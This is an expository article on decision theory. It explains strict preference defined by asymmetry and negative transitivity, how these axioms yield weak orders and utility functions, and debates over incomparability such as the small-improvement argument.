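# Strict preference as an asymmetric and negatively transitive relation, and what weaker preference relations allow

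## Preference as a relation between options

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Most of the theory rests on preference, the agent's ranking of one option above another. The options can be nearly anything, including holiday destinations, budgets, medical treatments, gambles, and whole states of the world. A common way to model a rational agent is to specify which options it strictly prefers to which others, and to require that these preferences satisfy two axioms, asymmetry and negative transitivity.

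### Relations on a set of options

Preference is always a comparison. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, points out that "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" is incomplete because it doesn't say what he prefers it to. Theorists therefore model preference as a binary relation, which either holds or fails to hold for each ordered pair of options. Three options, a, b and c, form nine ordered pairs, including (a, a), (a, b) and (b, a), and a binary relation on them is defined by which of the nine pairs it holds for. The order within a pair matters. If Ann is taller than Bob, the relation "taller than" holds for (Ann, Bob) but not for (Bob, Ann).

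At the start of *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) sets out four possibilities for any two options x and y: the relation holds in both directions, only from x to y, only from y to x, or in neither direction. Much of the later argument about preference concerns the last case.

Three relations do most of the work.

- Strict preference, x ≻ y: the agent prefers x to y. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee strictly prefers tea; someone who finds them equally good does not.
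- Weak preference, x ≿ y: the agent holds x to be at least as good as y. Both of those people weakly prefer tea to coffee. Someone who ranks coffee above tea does not.
- Indifference, x ∼ y: the agent holds x and y to be equally good, as most people do with two ten-pound notes. The tea lover is not indifferent between tea and coffee.

None of the three relations represents how strongly the agent feels. "I slightly prefer a to b" and "I love a and hate b" are both written as a ≻ b.

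Relations differ in their general properties. Most of Border's illustrations use family relations, which show these differences more clearly than preferences do.

| Property | Condition on a relation R | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | If x R y, then not y R x | "is the mother of" | "is a sibling of" |
| Transitivity | If x R y and y R z, then x R z | "is an ancestor of" | "is the mother of" |
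| Completeness | For every x and y, x R y or y R x | "was born no later than" | "is a sibling of" |
| Acyclicity | No chain x R y, y R z, … returns to x | "is an ancestor of" | "wins a majority vote against" |

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a person who judges options by three criteria and prefers whichever of two options ranks higher on most of them. The first criterion ranks the options a, b, c from best to worst, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Two criteria rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a, so the person's overall preference is cyclic even though each criterion ranks the options consistently.

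Asymmetry is a condition on strict preference: an agent who prefers tea to coffee does not also prefer coffee to tea. Completeness is a condition on weak preference. It cannot sensibly apply to strict preference, because a complete relation holds between every option and itself, and no one prefers an option to itself. Transitivity can apply to strict preference, weak preference and indifference. For strict preference, it is a stronger condition than acyclicity. An agent who prefers a to b and b to c, but has no preference between a and c, violates transitivity even though these preferences do not form a cycle.

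### Negative transitivity

The second axiom is less familiar than any of these, and it is much the stronger of the two. In its more usable form it reads:

If x ≻ y, then for every option z, x ≻ z or z ≻ y.

In words, once an agent prefers one option to another, any third option must fall below the better one or above the worse one. (It may do both, by falling in between.) The other form explains the name:

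If not x ≻ z and not z ≻ y, then not x ≻ y.

Negative transitivity means that the relation "is not preferred to" is transitive. If x is not preferred to z, and z is not preferred to y, then x is not preferred to y. This is equivalent to its contrapositive, which states that if x ≻ y, then x ≻ z or z ≻ y for every z. The two are contrapositives because "x ≻ z or z ≻ y" is false exactly when both x ≻ z and z ≻ y are false.

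Height satisfies the condition because all heights lie on a single scale. If Ann is taller than Bob, then any third person is shorter than Ann, taller than Bob, or both. Ancestry does not satisfy it, since a woman is her grandson's ancestor, but a person unrelated to them is neither her descendant nor his ancestor.

In an example from Fishburn, someone who has to fund a project feels that about $1,000 is the right sum, and likes an allocation less the further it is from $1,000 in either direction. She prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between $1,080 and either of them. This violates negative transitivity, which requires that if she prefers $955 to $950, she must also prefer $955 to $1,080 or $1,080 to $950. It is hard to see what she has done wrong. Fishburn, who builds much of his book on the axiom, concedes that it assumes people have "a rather uncanny power of preferential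 judgment". He has no such worry about asymmetry, which he calls an "obvious" condition.

### What "prefers" can mean

So far, ≻ has no interpretation. Writers apply it to real agents in at least three ways, and some disputes about the axioms are actually about which of the three is meant.

On the first reading, a preference is a comparative judgement that x is more desirable, or more worth choosing, than y. Osborne and Rubinstein treat it as a mental attitude that need not involve a choice. They note that people have preferences about the weather and about what they would have done had they lived 3,000 years ago. On the second reading, a preference is a disposition to choose, whether or not the occasion arises. Course notes from Simon Fraser University describe one version in terms of trade, in which the agent would give up y to get x, but would not give up x to get y. The third reading,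 which economists call revealed preference, is based only on observed choices. Its guiding principle, as Border states it, is that if a person chose x when y was available, an observer may infer that the person holds x to be at least as good as y.

Completeness is the property whose status depends most on how preference is interpreted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that if preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, provided the agent has to choose something. If preferences are judgements, completeness is doubtful. The entry gives the example of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more reaching the age of sixty, on which a person might well have no view. Border's example is a holiday in Cork or in Ayr. He may have no feeling that relates the two, and he distinguishes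 this from indifference, which is itself a felt relation. Osborne and Rubinstein picture preferences as answers to a questionnaire that offers, for each pair, "I prefer x to y", "I prefer y to x" and "I regard x and y as equally desirable". They secure completeness by assuming that everyone answers every question, but Border could not honestly tick any of the three answers for Cork and Ayr.

The choice readings make completeness easy to satisfy, because a person who must take one of two things takes one. But a single observation doesn't show whether she preferred it, thought the two equal, or tossed a coin. Border suggests asking people to strike out the options they reject and treating the rest as chosen, so that ties can show up. He adds that this works in a laboratory but not with shopping receipts or ballots. On the trading reading, an agent who refuses to swap x for y, and would equally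 refuse to swap y for x, has shown an absence of preference, but her refusals don't reveal whether she finds the two equal or has no view about them.

Whether preference is asymmetric also depends, though less obviously, on whether it concerns judgements or observed choices. For judgements, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* reports that writers usually take asymmetry to be part of what "prefers" means. For observed choices, it depends on how the observer describes them. Border imagines eating a burrito in the cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. If these are three choices from one menu, and each shows a strict preference for the dish he took over the dishes he left, then he prefers burritos to pasta and pasta to burritos. The observer could instead say that all three dishes are among those he chooses from the menu, or that he made one choice,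 of a three-day plan, which would leave a single observation and almost nothing to infer from it. Border leaves open which description is right.

Those who read preferences as judgements disagree about whether they must be transitive. The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", so anyone who judges one option better than another is committed to it. Larry Temkin, who has argued against transitivity, thinks that different features can matter in different comparisons. Someone might compare a first car with a second for speed, the second with a third for safety, and the first with the third for beauty, and there is no reason to expect those three judgements to be transitive. Broome's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that a fully described option has the same desirability whatever it is compared with. If the comparison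 changes how the agent sees the car, the description of the car should include that. There is less to argue about if preferences are read as a record of choices, since one can check whether the recorded choices are transitive.

Whether preferences are a guide to welfare also depends on how they are interpreted. Border cares about preferences mainly because people use them to evaluate policies, but he notes that Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec distinguish wanting a thing from liking it. If choices show only what people want, giving people what they choose may not leave them better off.

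Whatever follows from asymmetry and negative transitivity holds for any relation with those properties, including "taller than", so the deductions do not depend on how preference is interpreted. The interpretation does affect whether a given agent's preferences have these properties, and whether the agent is making a mistake if they don't. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford entry on decision theory, take preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them, though revealed preference has recent defenders, at least for empirical economics.

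### Two places to begin

Textbooks also differ over which relation comes first. Many start with weak preference and define the other two from it:

- x ≻ y means x ≿ y and not y ≿ x;
- x ∼ y means x ≿ y and y ≿ x.

Osborne and Rubinstein and both Stanford entries require weak preference to be complete and transitive. According to the Stanford entry on preferences, the usual reason for these requirements is convenience.

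Writers in the other tradition start with strict preference and require it to be asymmetric and negatively transitive. Two standard texts are Fishburn's book and David Kreps's *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988). Fishburn says that he came to favour this route for technical reasons, and because people tend to think in terms of preference rather than preference-or-indifference. *Decision Behavior* (Davies 2007), a set of course notes that follows Kreps's development, defines a preference relation as one that satisfies the two axioms. Writers in this tradition define weak preference, x ≿ y, as not y ≻ x.

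With that definition, the axioms for strict preference become the axioms for weak preference. Asymmetry rules out having both x ≻ y and y ≻ x, so at least one is false. Hence x ≿ y or y ≿ x, which is completeness. For transitivity, suppose x ≿ y and y ≿ z, meaning not y ≻ x and not z ≻ y. Negative transitivity then gives not z ≻ x, which means x ≿ z. Border, citing Kreps, states the full result that every complete and transitive weak preference corresponds to exactly one asymmetric and negatively transitive strict preference, and that translating from either to the other and back returns the original. This is presumably why the literature uses the name "weak order" for both.

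For agents who satisfy the axioms, whether to start from weak or strict preference is a matter of taste, but for other agents the choice affects the result. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a parent who holds x to be at least as good as y only when all her children do. If one child prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the parent holds neither option to be at least as good as the other, so her weak preference is incomplete. She has no strict preference between them either. The second tradition starts from strict preference and defines a ≿ b to mean that b is not strictly preferred to a. Under that definition both a ≿ b and b ≿ a hold, so the parent is classed as indifferent, even though she never judged the options equally good. Weak preference can distinguish four cases for a pair of options, but an asymmetric relation can distinguish only three, because it treats indifference and incomparability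 as the same case.

Fishburn uses "indifference" for any absence of strict preference, though he allows that such an absence need not come from judging the options equal. This usage makes the loss easy to miss, so "absence of preference" is a safer name for what he defines.

With three options, we can count the relations that satisfy both axioms. A relation on a, b and c either holds or fails for each of nine ordered pairs, including each option paired with itself, so there are 512 possible relations. Only 27 are asymmetric, since no option can bear the relation to itself and each of the three pairs of distinct options can go one way, the other way, or neither. Of these, 13 are also negatively transitive, and they are the rankings with ties allowed. The other 14 include two cycles. In another six, the agent prefers a to b and b to c, say, but has no preference between a and c. In the last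 six, the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between the third and either of them, like the funder with her $1,080. A cycle seems problematic, but it is much less clear that the funder's pattern is, and her preferences are not unusual. This raises the question of which agents the two axioms describe and which they leave out.

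## What the two axioms imply and why they were chosen

Together, asymmetry (a condition on pairs of options) and negative transitivity (a condition on triples) determine the shape of an agent's whole ranking. An agent who satisfies both sorts her options into levels. She prefers each option to every option on a lower level and has no preference between options on the same level. The proof is short, and where it uses each axiom matters, because negative transitivity is controversial and asymmetry hardly is.

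### From the axioms to levels

The two axioms imply that strict preference is transitive. Suppose the agent prefers x to y and y to z. Negative transitivity, applied to x ≻ y with z as the third option, gives x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Asymmetry rules out z ≻ y, because she prefers y to z. So she prefers x to z.

Absence of preference is transitive as well. Suppose she has no preference between x and y, and none between y and z. Then not x ≻ y and not y ≻ z, so not x ≻ z by negative transitivity. The same argument from z through y to x gives not z ≻ x. She therefore has no preference between x and z, and the proof does not use asymmetry.

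It also follows that if she has no preference between two options, they compare in the same way with every other option. If she prefers x to y and has no preference between y and z, negative transitivity again gives x ≻ z or z ≻ y. But z ≻ y is false by assumption, so she prefers x to z. Similarly, if she has no preference between w and x and prefers x to y, she prefers w to y.

To form the levels, we group each option with every option that ties with it, meaning that she prefers neither to the other. Each option belongs to its own group, since asymmetry prevents her from preferring an option to itself. Because absence of preference is transitive, any two groups that share a member are the same group. If two options are in different groups, she must prefer one of them to the other. The members of a group all compare alike with outsiders, so she then prefers every member of one group to every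 member of the other.

Suppose a traveller has six books: two novels, three biographies and a phone directory. She prefers each novel to every biography and to the directory, and each biography to the directory. She has no other preferences. Her preferences satisfy both axioms, and they divide the books into three levels.

Fishburn proves all of this in a single theorem. According to Droganova and Iliev (2013), in *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I*, the construction is older than its use in economics. They found a more general version among the exercises in a textbook by Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians. Bourbaki's version requires only a transitive strict preference. It puts two options on the same level whenever a chain of options connects them with no preference between each option and the next. This always produces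 levels, but it can erase some preferences. If the funder prefers $955 to $950 but has no preference between $1,080 and either of them, all three sums go on one level, and her preference for $955 is lost. Negative transitivity prevents this because it rules out a preference between any two options connected by such a chain.

The earlier result that weak preference is complete and transitive is easy to see in terms of levels, because x ≿ y, defined as "not y ≻ x", holds when x is on the same level as y or a higher one.

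Conversely, if a weak preference ≿ is complete and transitive, and x ≻ y means "not y ≿ x", then ≻ satisfies both axioms. It is asymmetric because if x ≻ y and y ≻ x both held, neither option would be at least as good as the other, which contradicts completeness. It is negatively transitive because if neither x ≻ z nor z ≻ y holds, then z ≿ x and y ≿ z, so y ≿ x by transitivity, and therefore x ≻ y does not hold.

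Droganova and Iliev also consider weak preferences that may be incomplete. If the strict part of such a preference is negatively transitive, the options still fall into levels, but a single level can contain several groups. Options within a group are equal, while options in different groups of the same level are incomparable.

### How negative transitivity differs from transitive indifference

Given asymmetry, negative transitivity is equivalent to the transitivity of both strict preference and indifference, where "indifference" means the absence of strict preference, as Fishburn uses the word. Negative transitivity is therefore stronger than transitive indifference, though the two are easy to confuse. Every agent who satisfies the two axioms has transitive indifference, so it doesn't need to be added as a third axiom, and a model of an agent with intransitive indifference must drop at least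 one of the two.

The derivation above covers one direction. For the other, assume asymmetry and both kinds of transitivity, and suppose that negative transitivity fails. Then there are options x, y and z with x ≻ y but neither x ≻ z nor z ≻ y. There are three cases.

- If z ≻ x, then z ≻ x and x ≻ y give z ≻ y, which is false by assumption.
- If y ≻ z, then x ≻ y and y ≻ z give x ≻ z, which is also false by assumption.
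- Otherwise the agent has no preference between x and z and none between z and y. She then has no preference between x and y, although she prefers x to y.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so negative transitivity holds.

Transitive indifference does not by itself guarantee negative transitivity. An agent might prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. She lacks a preference only between each option and itself, so her indifference is trivially transitive. But because she prefers a to b, negative transitivity requires her to prefer a to c or c to b, and she does neither. Transitive strict preference is not enough by itself either. The funder has only one strict preference among her three sums, so her strict preferences are trivially transitive, but she still violates negative transitivity.

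Even when a person's lack of preference between options is transitive, it need not mean that she judges them equal. For example, someone who has no view about how Cork, Ayr and Bruges compare as holiday destinations satisfies both axioms, and the three incomparable options form one level. O'Callaghan (2015), in *Axioms for parametric continuity of utility when the topology is coarse*, uses "indifference" for any transitive incomparability.

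### Four classes of preference over three options

Of the 27 asymmetric relations on three options, 13 are weak orders. One of these ties all three options, six put one option above or below a tied pair, and six rank the options from first to third. Each of the other 14 violates negative transitivity in one of three ways.

| Class | Number | Example | Strict preference transitive? | Absence of preference transitive? |
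|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak orders | 13 | a ≻ b, a ≻ c, no preference between b and c | Yes | Yes |
| Lone preferences | 6 | a ≻ b, no preference between c and either | Yes | No |
| Broken chains | 6 | a ≻ b, b ≻ c, no preference between a and c | No | Yes |
| Cycles | 2 | a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | No | Yes |

The weak orders and the lone preferences together make up the 19 strict partial orders on three options. Adding the broken chains gives the 25 acyclic relations.

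No relation in the table fails both tests, because failing both takes at least four options and the table covers only three. If an agent prefers a to b and b to c but not a to c, and has no preference between a fourth option d and any of them, then neither her strict preference nor her absence of preference is transitive.

Negative transitivity also excludes a larger share of asymmetric relations as the number of options grows. Of the 729 asymmetric relations on four options, only 75 are weak orders. Of the 59,049 on five options, only 541 are, which is less than one per cent. These counts indicate how much an economist assumes about someone by adopting the two axioms. They don't show how many people satisfy the axioms, because they give every relation the same weight.

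### Utility functions

A utility function u gives each option a number, and it represents the agent's preferences if x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y). If the set of options is finite and the agent satisfies the axioms, we can construct one by setting u(x) to the number of options she likes less than x. For the traveller, each novel gets 4 (there are three biographies and a directory below it), each biography gets 1, and the directory gets 0. The same construction works in general. If she prefers x to y, then by transitivity she also prefers x to everything below y, so x has at least one more option below it than y does, namely y itself, and gets a higher number. If she has no preference between x and y, the same options are below both, and they get the same number.

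Counting does not work when there are infinitely many levels. There may be no lowest level to count from and no next level to count. If an agent prefers larger fractions to smaller ones, for example, there is another level between any two.

Fishburn's second theorem deals with this, provided that the levels are countable, meaning that they can be put in a list with a first member, a second, and so on, even if the list never ends. Whole numbers and fractions are countable, but the real numbers, which include every point on a line, are not. The proof goes through the list and gives each level a number in turn. The first level gets 0. The level in position m gets m if it is above all the earlier ones and −m if it is below them all. Otherwise, it gets a fraction between the numbers of the nearest earlier levels above and below it. There is always such a fraction, so no earlier number has to change.

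Only the levels need to be countable. Someone who divides all possible room temperatures into comfortable and uncomfortable has uncountably many options but only two levels, so two numbers are enough.

The converse is simpler to prove and holds for sets of any size. If u represents the agent's preferences, they satisfy both axioms because "greater than" does. No two numbers are each greater than the other. And if u(x) > u(y), any third number is less than u(x) or greater than u(y), because a number at least as large as u(x) is also greater than u(y). So for countable sets, an agent has a utility function if and only if her preferences satisfy the two axioms.

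If the set is uncountable, a utility function requires an extra condition. There must be a countable collection of levels such that, whenever one level is above another and neither is in the collection, some level in the collection lies between them. The fractions are such a collection among the real numbers. Without the exemption for levels in the collection, the condition would exclude a ranking with just two levels, which have nothing between them. Davies omits the exemption. Fishburn shows that the condition and the two axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a utility function. Droganova and Iliev trace this result to a criterion in the work of the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff. Fishburn concedes that the condition has no simple intuitive interpretation.

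The standard example of a preference that violates it is lexicographic, named after the way dictionaries order words. Suppose a patient compares treatments by how many years she will live and how much money she will have left. She prefers whichever treatment gives her more years, however small the difference, and considers the money only if the years are exactly equal. Davies notes that people often say human life comes before anything else, which is literally true of this patient's preferences.

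The patient satisfies both axioms and ranks all the treatments, with one treatment on each level. But if years and money can take any real value, no utility function represents her preferences. Border gives a short proof. Suppose that a utility function u does represent them. For every number of years r, she prefers r years with $1 to r years with nothing, so u gives the first a higher number, and we can choose a fraction between the two numbers. If s is greater than r, she prefers s years with nothing to r years with $1, so the fraction for s is higher than the fraction for r. Every real number r would therefore have its own fraction, which is impossible because the fractions are countable and the real numbers are not.

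For options that consist of quantities, Fishburn offers a condition that is easier to interpret. An agent who satisfies the axioms and always prefers more to less has a utility function if, whenever x ≻ y ≻ z, some weighted average of x and z is better than y and another is worse. The patient doesn't meet this condition. Let x be eleven years with nothing, y ten years with $1, and z ten years with nothing. Every average that gives x any weight comes to more than ten years, so she prefers it to y.

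An observer might never notice that a shopper's preferences have no utility function. Border points out that a shopper with lexicographic preferences over two goods spends her whole budget on the first good, just as she would if her utility were the quantity of that good. But he also describes a shopper, based on an example of Marcel Richter's, who wants the largest possible total quantity of the two goods and, if totals are equal, as much as possible of the second. No utility function reproduces her purchases at every price, but the argument for this uses uncountably many prices. An observer could record only finitely many bundles, and because a finite set is countable, her preferences over those bundles have a utility function.

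When a utility function does exist, it represents only the order of the options. The traveller's books could have the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1, instead of 4, 1 and 0. The gaps between the numbers therefore don't measure how much more she likes one book than another, and averages of the numbers don't show how she ranks gambles. Suppose she can have a biography for certain, or toss a coin for a novel or the directory. The average for the coin toss equals the biography's number with 3, 2 and 1, is higher with 4, 1 and 0, and is lower with 4, 3 and 0, but all three sets of numbers represent the same preferences between the books. Her ranking of the books doesn't determine whether she would take the gamble. A theory of that choice needs her preferences between gambles, and further axioms about them.

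### Reasons for choosing these axioms

O'Callaghan describes the two axioms as standard for theories that start from strict preference. Part of their appeal is that two short conditions yield transitive preference, levels and, for countable sets, a utility function. The usual axioms for weak preference, completeness and transitivity, are also short and yield the same results, so economy is no reason to prefer the axioms for strict preference.

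The economy of using two axioms also has a drawback, because negative transitivity combines a plausible condition, that strict preference is transitive, with a doubtful one, that indifference is transitive. Border thinks that any sensible notion of strict preference must be asymmetric and transitive. He is less sure about indifference, because people cannot detect very small differences. For every n, he is indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar in his coffee, but he is not indifferent between one microgram and ten million. Fishburn also appeals to common sense for transitive strict preference, but has no similar argument that absence of preference is transitive. A reader who accepts negative transitivity has to accept both conditions, whereas separate axioms would let the reader accept one and question the other.

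Another argument for starting from strict preference is that it seems easier to observe than indifference. The argument has some merit, although choosing x when y was available doesn't show that a person strictly prefers x. Border mentions a stricter test, championed by the economist Hal Varian, which requires that y was also cheaper. Assuming she always wants more, buying x then shows that she strictly prefers it, because if she had found the two equally good, she would have bought y and spent the difference on something else. No such test establishes indifference, because an observer would still have to rule out that she has no view on how x and y compare.

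But negative transitivity is partly about absences of preference. To show that the funder violates it, an observer must establish that she prefers $955 to $950, that she doesn't prefer $955 to $1,080, and that she doesn't prefer $1,080 to $950. A record of the strict preferences she has revealed can establish only the first, since a preference may be missing from the record because nobody has offered her the right choice. Any record of strict preferences without a cycle fits some weak order, because one can always add preferences until the options form a ranking. A record can therefore refute negative transitivity only if it contains a cycle, or a pair of options that she prefers in both directions. If observers can see only strict preference, that is a reason to take it as the basic relation, but it also makes the second axiom very hard to test against the first.

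The axioms were chosen mainly for their connection with utility. It is a theorem that an agent's preferences must satisfy both axioms if a single function u represents them, with x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y). The axioms are also sufficient for such a function to exist when the set of alternatives is countable, but not always when it is uncountable. The theorem shows what a theorist must assume to use a utility function, but not that an agent without one is making a mistake.

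Some uses of utility also require less than the two axioms. Fishburn proves that if strict preference is asymmetric and transitive, and the set of options is countable, there is a function u with u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y. However, a higher number no longer implies a preference. His proof relies on Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 result that any strict partial order can be extended, by adding preferences and removing none, until it ranks every pair of options. Because the set is countable, the extended ranking has a utility function.

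For the funder, such a function might assign 1 to $950, 2 to $955 and 3 to $1,080. Any other number for $1,080 would also work, since she has no preference that involves it, so these numbers don't imply that she prefers $1,080 to $955. But if she always takes the available option with the highest number, she never passes up one she prefers to it, because that option would have a higher number.

On a countable set, a one-way function of this kind exists exactly when the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Fishburn leaves the proof as an exercise. With three options, 25 of the 27 relations meet this condition, namely the weak orders, the lone preferences and the broken chains. The full two-way function exists only for the 13 weak orders. Droganova and Iliev cite the economist Efe Ok, who argues that utility theory would benefit from being extended to incomplete preferences.

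## What an absence of preference can mean

A shopper compares baskets of rice and oil. She prefers ten kilos of rice and ten litres of oil, written (10, 10), to nine of each, (9, 9), because the first basket has more of both. A third basket, (15, 6), has more rice than either of these but less oil. Since she prefers (10, 10) to (9, 9), negative transitivity requires her to prefer (10, 10) to (15, 6), or (15, 6) to (9, 9), or both. But she may find both comparisons too hard to make.

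The requirement is stricter when the equal baskets are closer together. She also prefers (10, 10) to (9.9, 9.9), so she must place (15, 6) either below (10, 10) or above (9.9, 9.9). There can be at most one quantity t for which she has no preference between (15, 6) and (t, t). If there were two, she would prefer the larger equal basket to the smaller but have no preference between (15, 6) and either, which would violate the axiom. So she needs something close to an exact exchange rate between rice and oil. If she adds the quantities, (15, 6) is worth 10.5 of each. If she goes by whichever good she has less of, because rice is little use to her without oil to cook it in, (15, 6) is worth only 6 of each. A shopper who can't decide between these two methods has no preference between (15, 6) and any equal basket from just over 6 of each to just under 10.5.

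She probably isn't indifferent between (15, 6) and (10, 10). If she thought them equally good, she would presumably think (15, 6) better than (9, 9), and she doesn't. Perhaps she has never considered the question, or has considered it and can't tell, or believes that there is no right answer, but a list of her strict preferences can't show which of these is true.

If a shopkeeper made her take one basket from each pair, her choices might form a cycle. She would always take (10, 10) over (9, 9), but she might take (15, 6) over (10, 10) one day and (9, 9) over (15, 6) the next. Her choices would be complete, even though her judgements are incomplete and contain no cycle. An observer who saw only her choices might think her inconsistent, when in fact she found two of the three comparisons too hard.

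### Whether weak preference is more fundamental

Textbooks often present the axioms for strict and weak preference as equivalent, so that strict preference is asymmetric and negatively transitive exactly when weak preference is complete and transitive. Rechenauer (2008), in *On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference*, objects that the proof defines weak preference in a way that already makes it complete. If x ≿ y means "not y ≻ x", the asymmetry of ≻ alone makes ≿ complete, however little the agent has thought about the options.

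Suppose instead that weak preference is a judgement in its own right, and that strict preference is defined from it. A complete and transitive weak preference still yields a strict preference that satisfies both axioms, but the converse no longer holds. The person with no view about how Cork, Ayr and Bruges compare satisfies both axioms for strict preference, yet her weak preference is incomplete.

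Her weak preference can be intransitive as well. Suppose she judges Cork and Ayr equally good, and Ayr and Bruges equally good, but has no view about Cork and Bruges. She still has no strict preferences, so she satisfies both axioms, but transitivity would require her to judge Cork at least as good as Bruges. Adding completeness is enough to restore the original proof, because x ≿ y then holds exactly when y ≻ x does not.

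Rechenauer takes this breakdown as a reason to accept weak preference as the more fundamental relation. If "more fundamental" means more informative, he is right, because weak preference, unlike strict preference, separates ties from gaps. If she has no strict preferences among Cork, Ayr and Bruges, five transitive weak preference relations are possible. All three holidays may be equal, all three may be incomparable, or any one of the three pairs may be equal while the third holiday is incomparable to both.

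A theory can avoid starting from weak preference by taking strict preference and indifference as separate basic relations and defining "at least as good as" to mean that one or the other holds. This gives the same four cases for each pair of options. It also matches the questionnaire in Osborne and Rubinstein, with a fourth answer added for people like Border who would tick none of the three. The failure of the equivalence therefore shows only that strict preference is not enough by itself, which is a weaker conclusion than Rechenauer's.

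A theorist can sometimes use strict preferences to tell indifference from incomparability. One simple test treats a person as indifferent between two options if both compare in the same way with every other option, and treats the two as incomparable if some third option compares differently with each. By this test, the shopper's (15, 6) and (9, 9) are incomparable, because she prefers (10, 10) to (9, 9) but not to (15, 6). Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, discusses a more careful definition of weak preference from his work with Tsogbadral Galaabaatar. This definition allows preferences to be incomplete, separates indifference from incomparability, and agrees with the customary definitions when preferences are complete.

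The simple test cannot distinguish gaps from ties when an agent satisfies both axioms. All the options on any one of her levels compare in the same way with everything else, so every gap passes the test for a tie. Rechenauer's objection is therefore strongest for the agents to whom textbooks apply the equivalence.

### Gaps when negative transitivity holds

An agent can have gaps and still satisfy negative transitivity, but the gaps can occur only between options on the same level. This follows from Droganova and Iliev's theorem about levels and groups, which assumes that her weak preference is transitive and reflexive (each option is at least as good as itself).

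Suppose someone is choosing between Rome, Cork, Kinsale, Ayr and staying at home. She prefers Rome to all the other options, and any trip to staying at home. She judges Cork and Kinsale equally good, and has no view about how Ayr compares with either. Of the ten pairs of options, seven are strict preferences, one is a tie and two are gaps. Rome is on the top level, home is on the bottom level, and the other three share the middle level, where Cork and Kinsale form one group and Ayr forms another. Because Cork and Kinsale are equal, Ayr must be incomparable to both or to neither. For example, if she judged Kinsale at least as good as Ayr, she would have to judge Cork at least as good as Ayr too.

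Droganova and Iliev also prove the converse. Ranking the levels in any order and dividing each into mutually incomparable groups of equal options always gives a transitive weak preference with a negatively transitive strict part. Three options allow 29 reflexive and transitive weak preferences. Thirteen are complete, ten have gaps only within a level, and six have a strict part that is not negatively transitive.

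Suppose the Cork holiday becomes slightly cheaper. A slight improvement like this is called a sweetening, and we can write the improved holiday as Cork+. She prefers Cork+ to Cork, so by negative transitivity she must prefer Cork+ to Ayr or Ayr to Cork. She doesn't prefer Ayr to Cork, so she must prefer Cork+ to Ayr. This holds for any discount, even one cent, provided that she prefers to pay a cent less. Similarly, if Cork became a cent more expensive, she would have to prefer Ayr.

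This severely restricts anyone who compares things of different kinds. Suppose a critic ranks three novels from best to worst and three operas from best to worst, but sees no basis for comparing a novel with an opera. She then has no preference in any of the nine pairs of a novel and an opera. Negative transitivity allows her to have no preference in at most three of these pairs, one for each opera, because it rules out preferring one novel to another while having no preference between an opera and either of them. So the axiom requires her to have a preference in at least six of the nine pairs.

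### The small-improvement argument

A lack of preference between two options often seems to persist when one of them is slightly improved. Someone who has no preference between a career in law and one in music may still have none if the law firm offers her another $1,000 a year. The small-improvement argument uses cases like this to show that an absence of preference need not be indifference. Ronald de Sousa first presented it in 1974, according to Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. De Sousa's example was a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, or between her virtue and $1,500, although she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. Ruth Chang, who has defended the argument at the greatest length, uses a choice between law and philosophy.

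Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with the raise, and B the musical career. The argument has four premises.

1. She does not prefer A to B, and she does not prefer B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, then she prefers A+ to B.

Suppose she is indifferent between A and B. Then premises 2 and 4 imply that she prefers A+ to B, which contradicts premise 3. So she is not indifferent between them. Since she also prefers neither (premise 1), she has a preferential gap between A and B, and her preferences are incomplete.

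Premise 4 is easy to overlook, and Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter claim that the argument needs no assumption about transitivity. They reason that if A and B are equal, we can replace B with A in premise 3, which gives the absurd result that she does not prefer A+ to A. Raleigh answers that logic alone permits this substitution only if A and B are the same career. Two different careers can be equally good, and the assumption that equally good options are interchangeable in every comparison implies premise 4.

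The first three premises alone contradict negative transitivity. Since she prefers A+ to A, the axiom requires her to prefer either A+ to B or B to A. Premise 3 rules out the first preference, and premise 1 rules out the second.

Conversely, if strict preference is transitive, every violation of negative transitivity has this pattern. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, but prefers neither x to z nor z to y. She can't prefer y to z, because by transitivity she would then prefer x to z. So the first three premises hold with x as A+, y as A and z as B. The shopper's baskets (10, 10), (9, 9) and (15, 6) fit this pattern, as do the funder's $955, $950 and $1,080. The improvement from A to A+ doesn't have to be small, although a small one makes premise 3 easier to believe.

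The first three premises are therefore enough to show that she violates negative transitivity. Premise 4 is needed only for the further claim that she has a gap between A and B rather than being indifferent between them.

Raleigh's main objection is that the argument also works in reverse. Suppose her preferences are complete, so that she must prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent between them. By premise 1, she is indifferent. But she prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A+ to B, so premise 4 is false. Completeness and the four premises can't all be true, and the example doesn't show which to give up. Raleigh thinks the choice depends on other arguments about transitivity and completeness, including disputed ones about whether agents who violate them can be exploited. His own "weak intuitions" favour keeping transitivity, and he quotes Robert Aumann's remark from 1962 that completeness is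 perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

### Intransitive or incomplete

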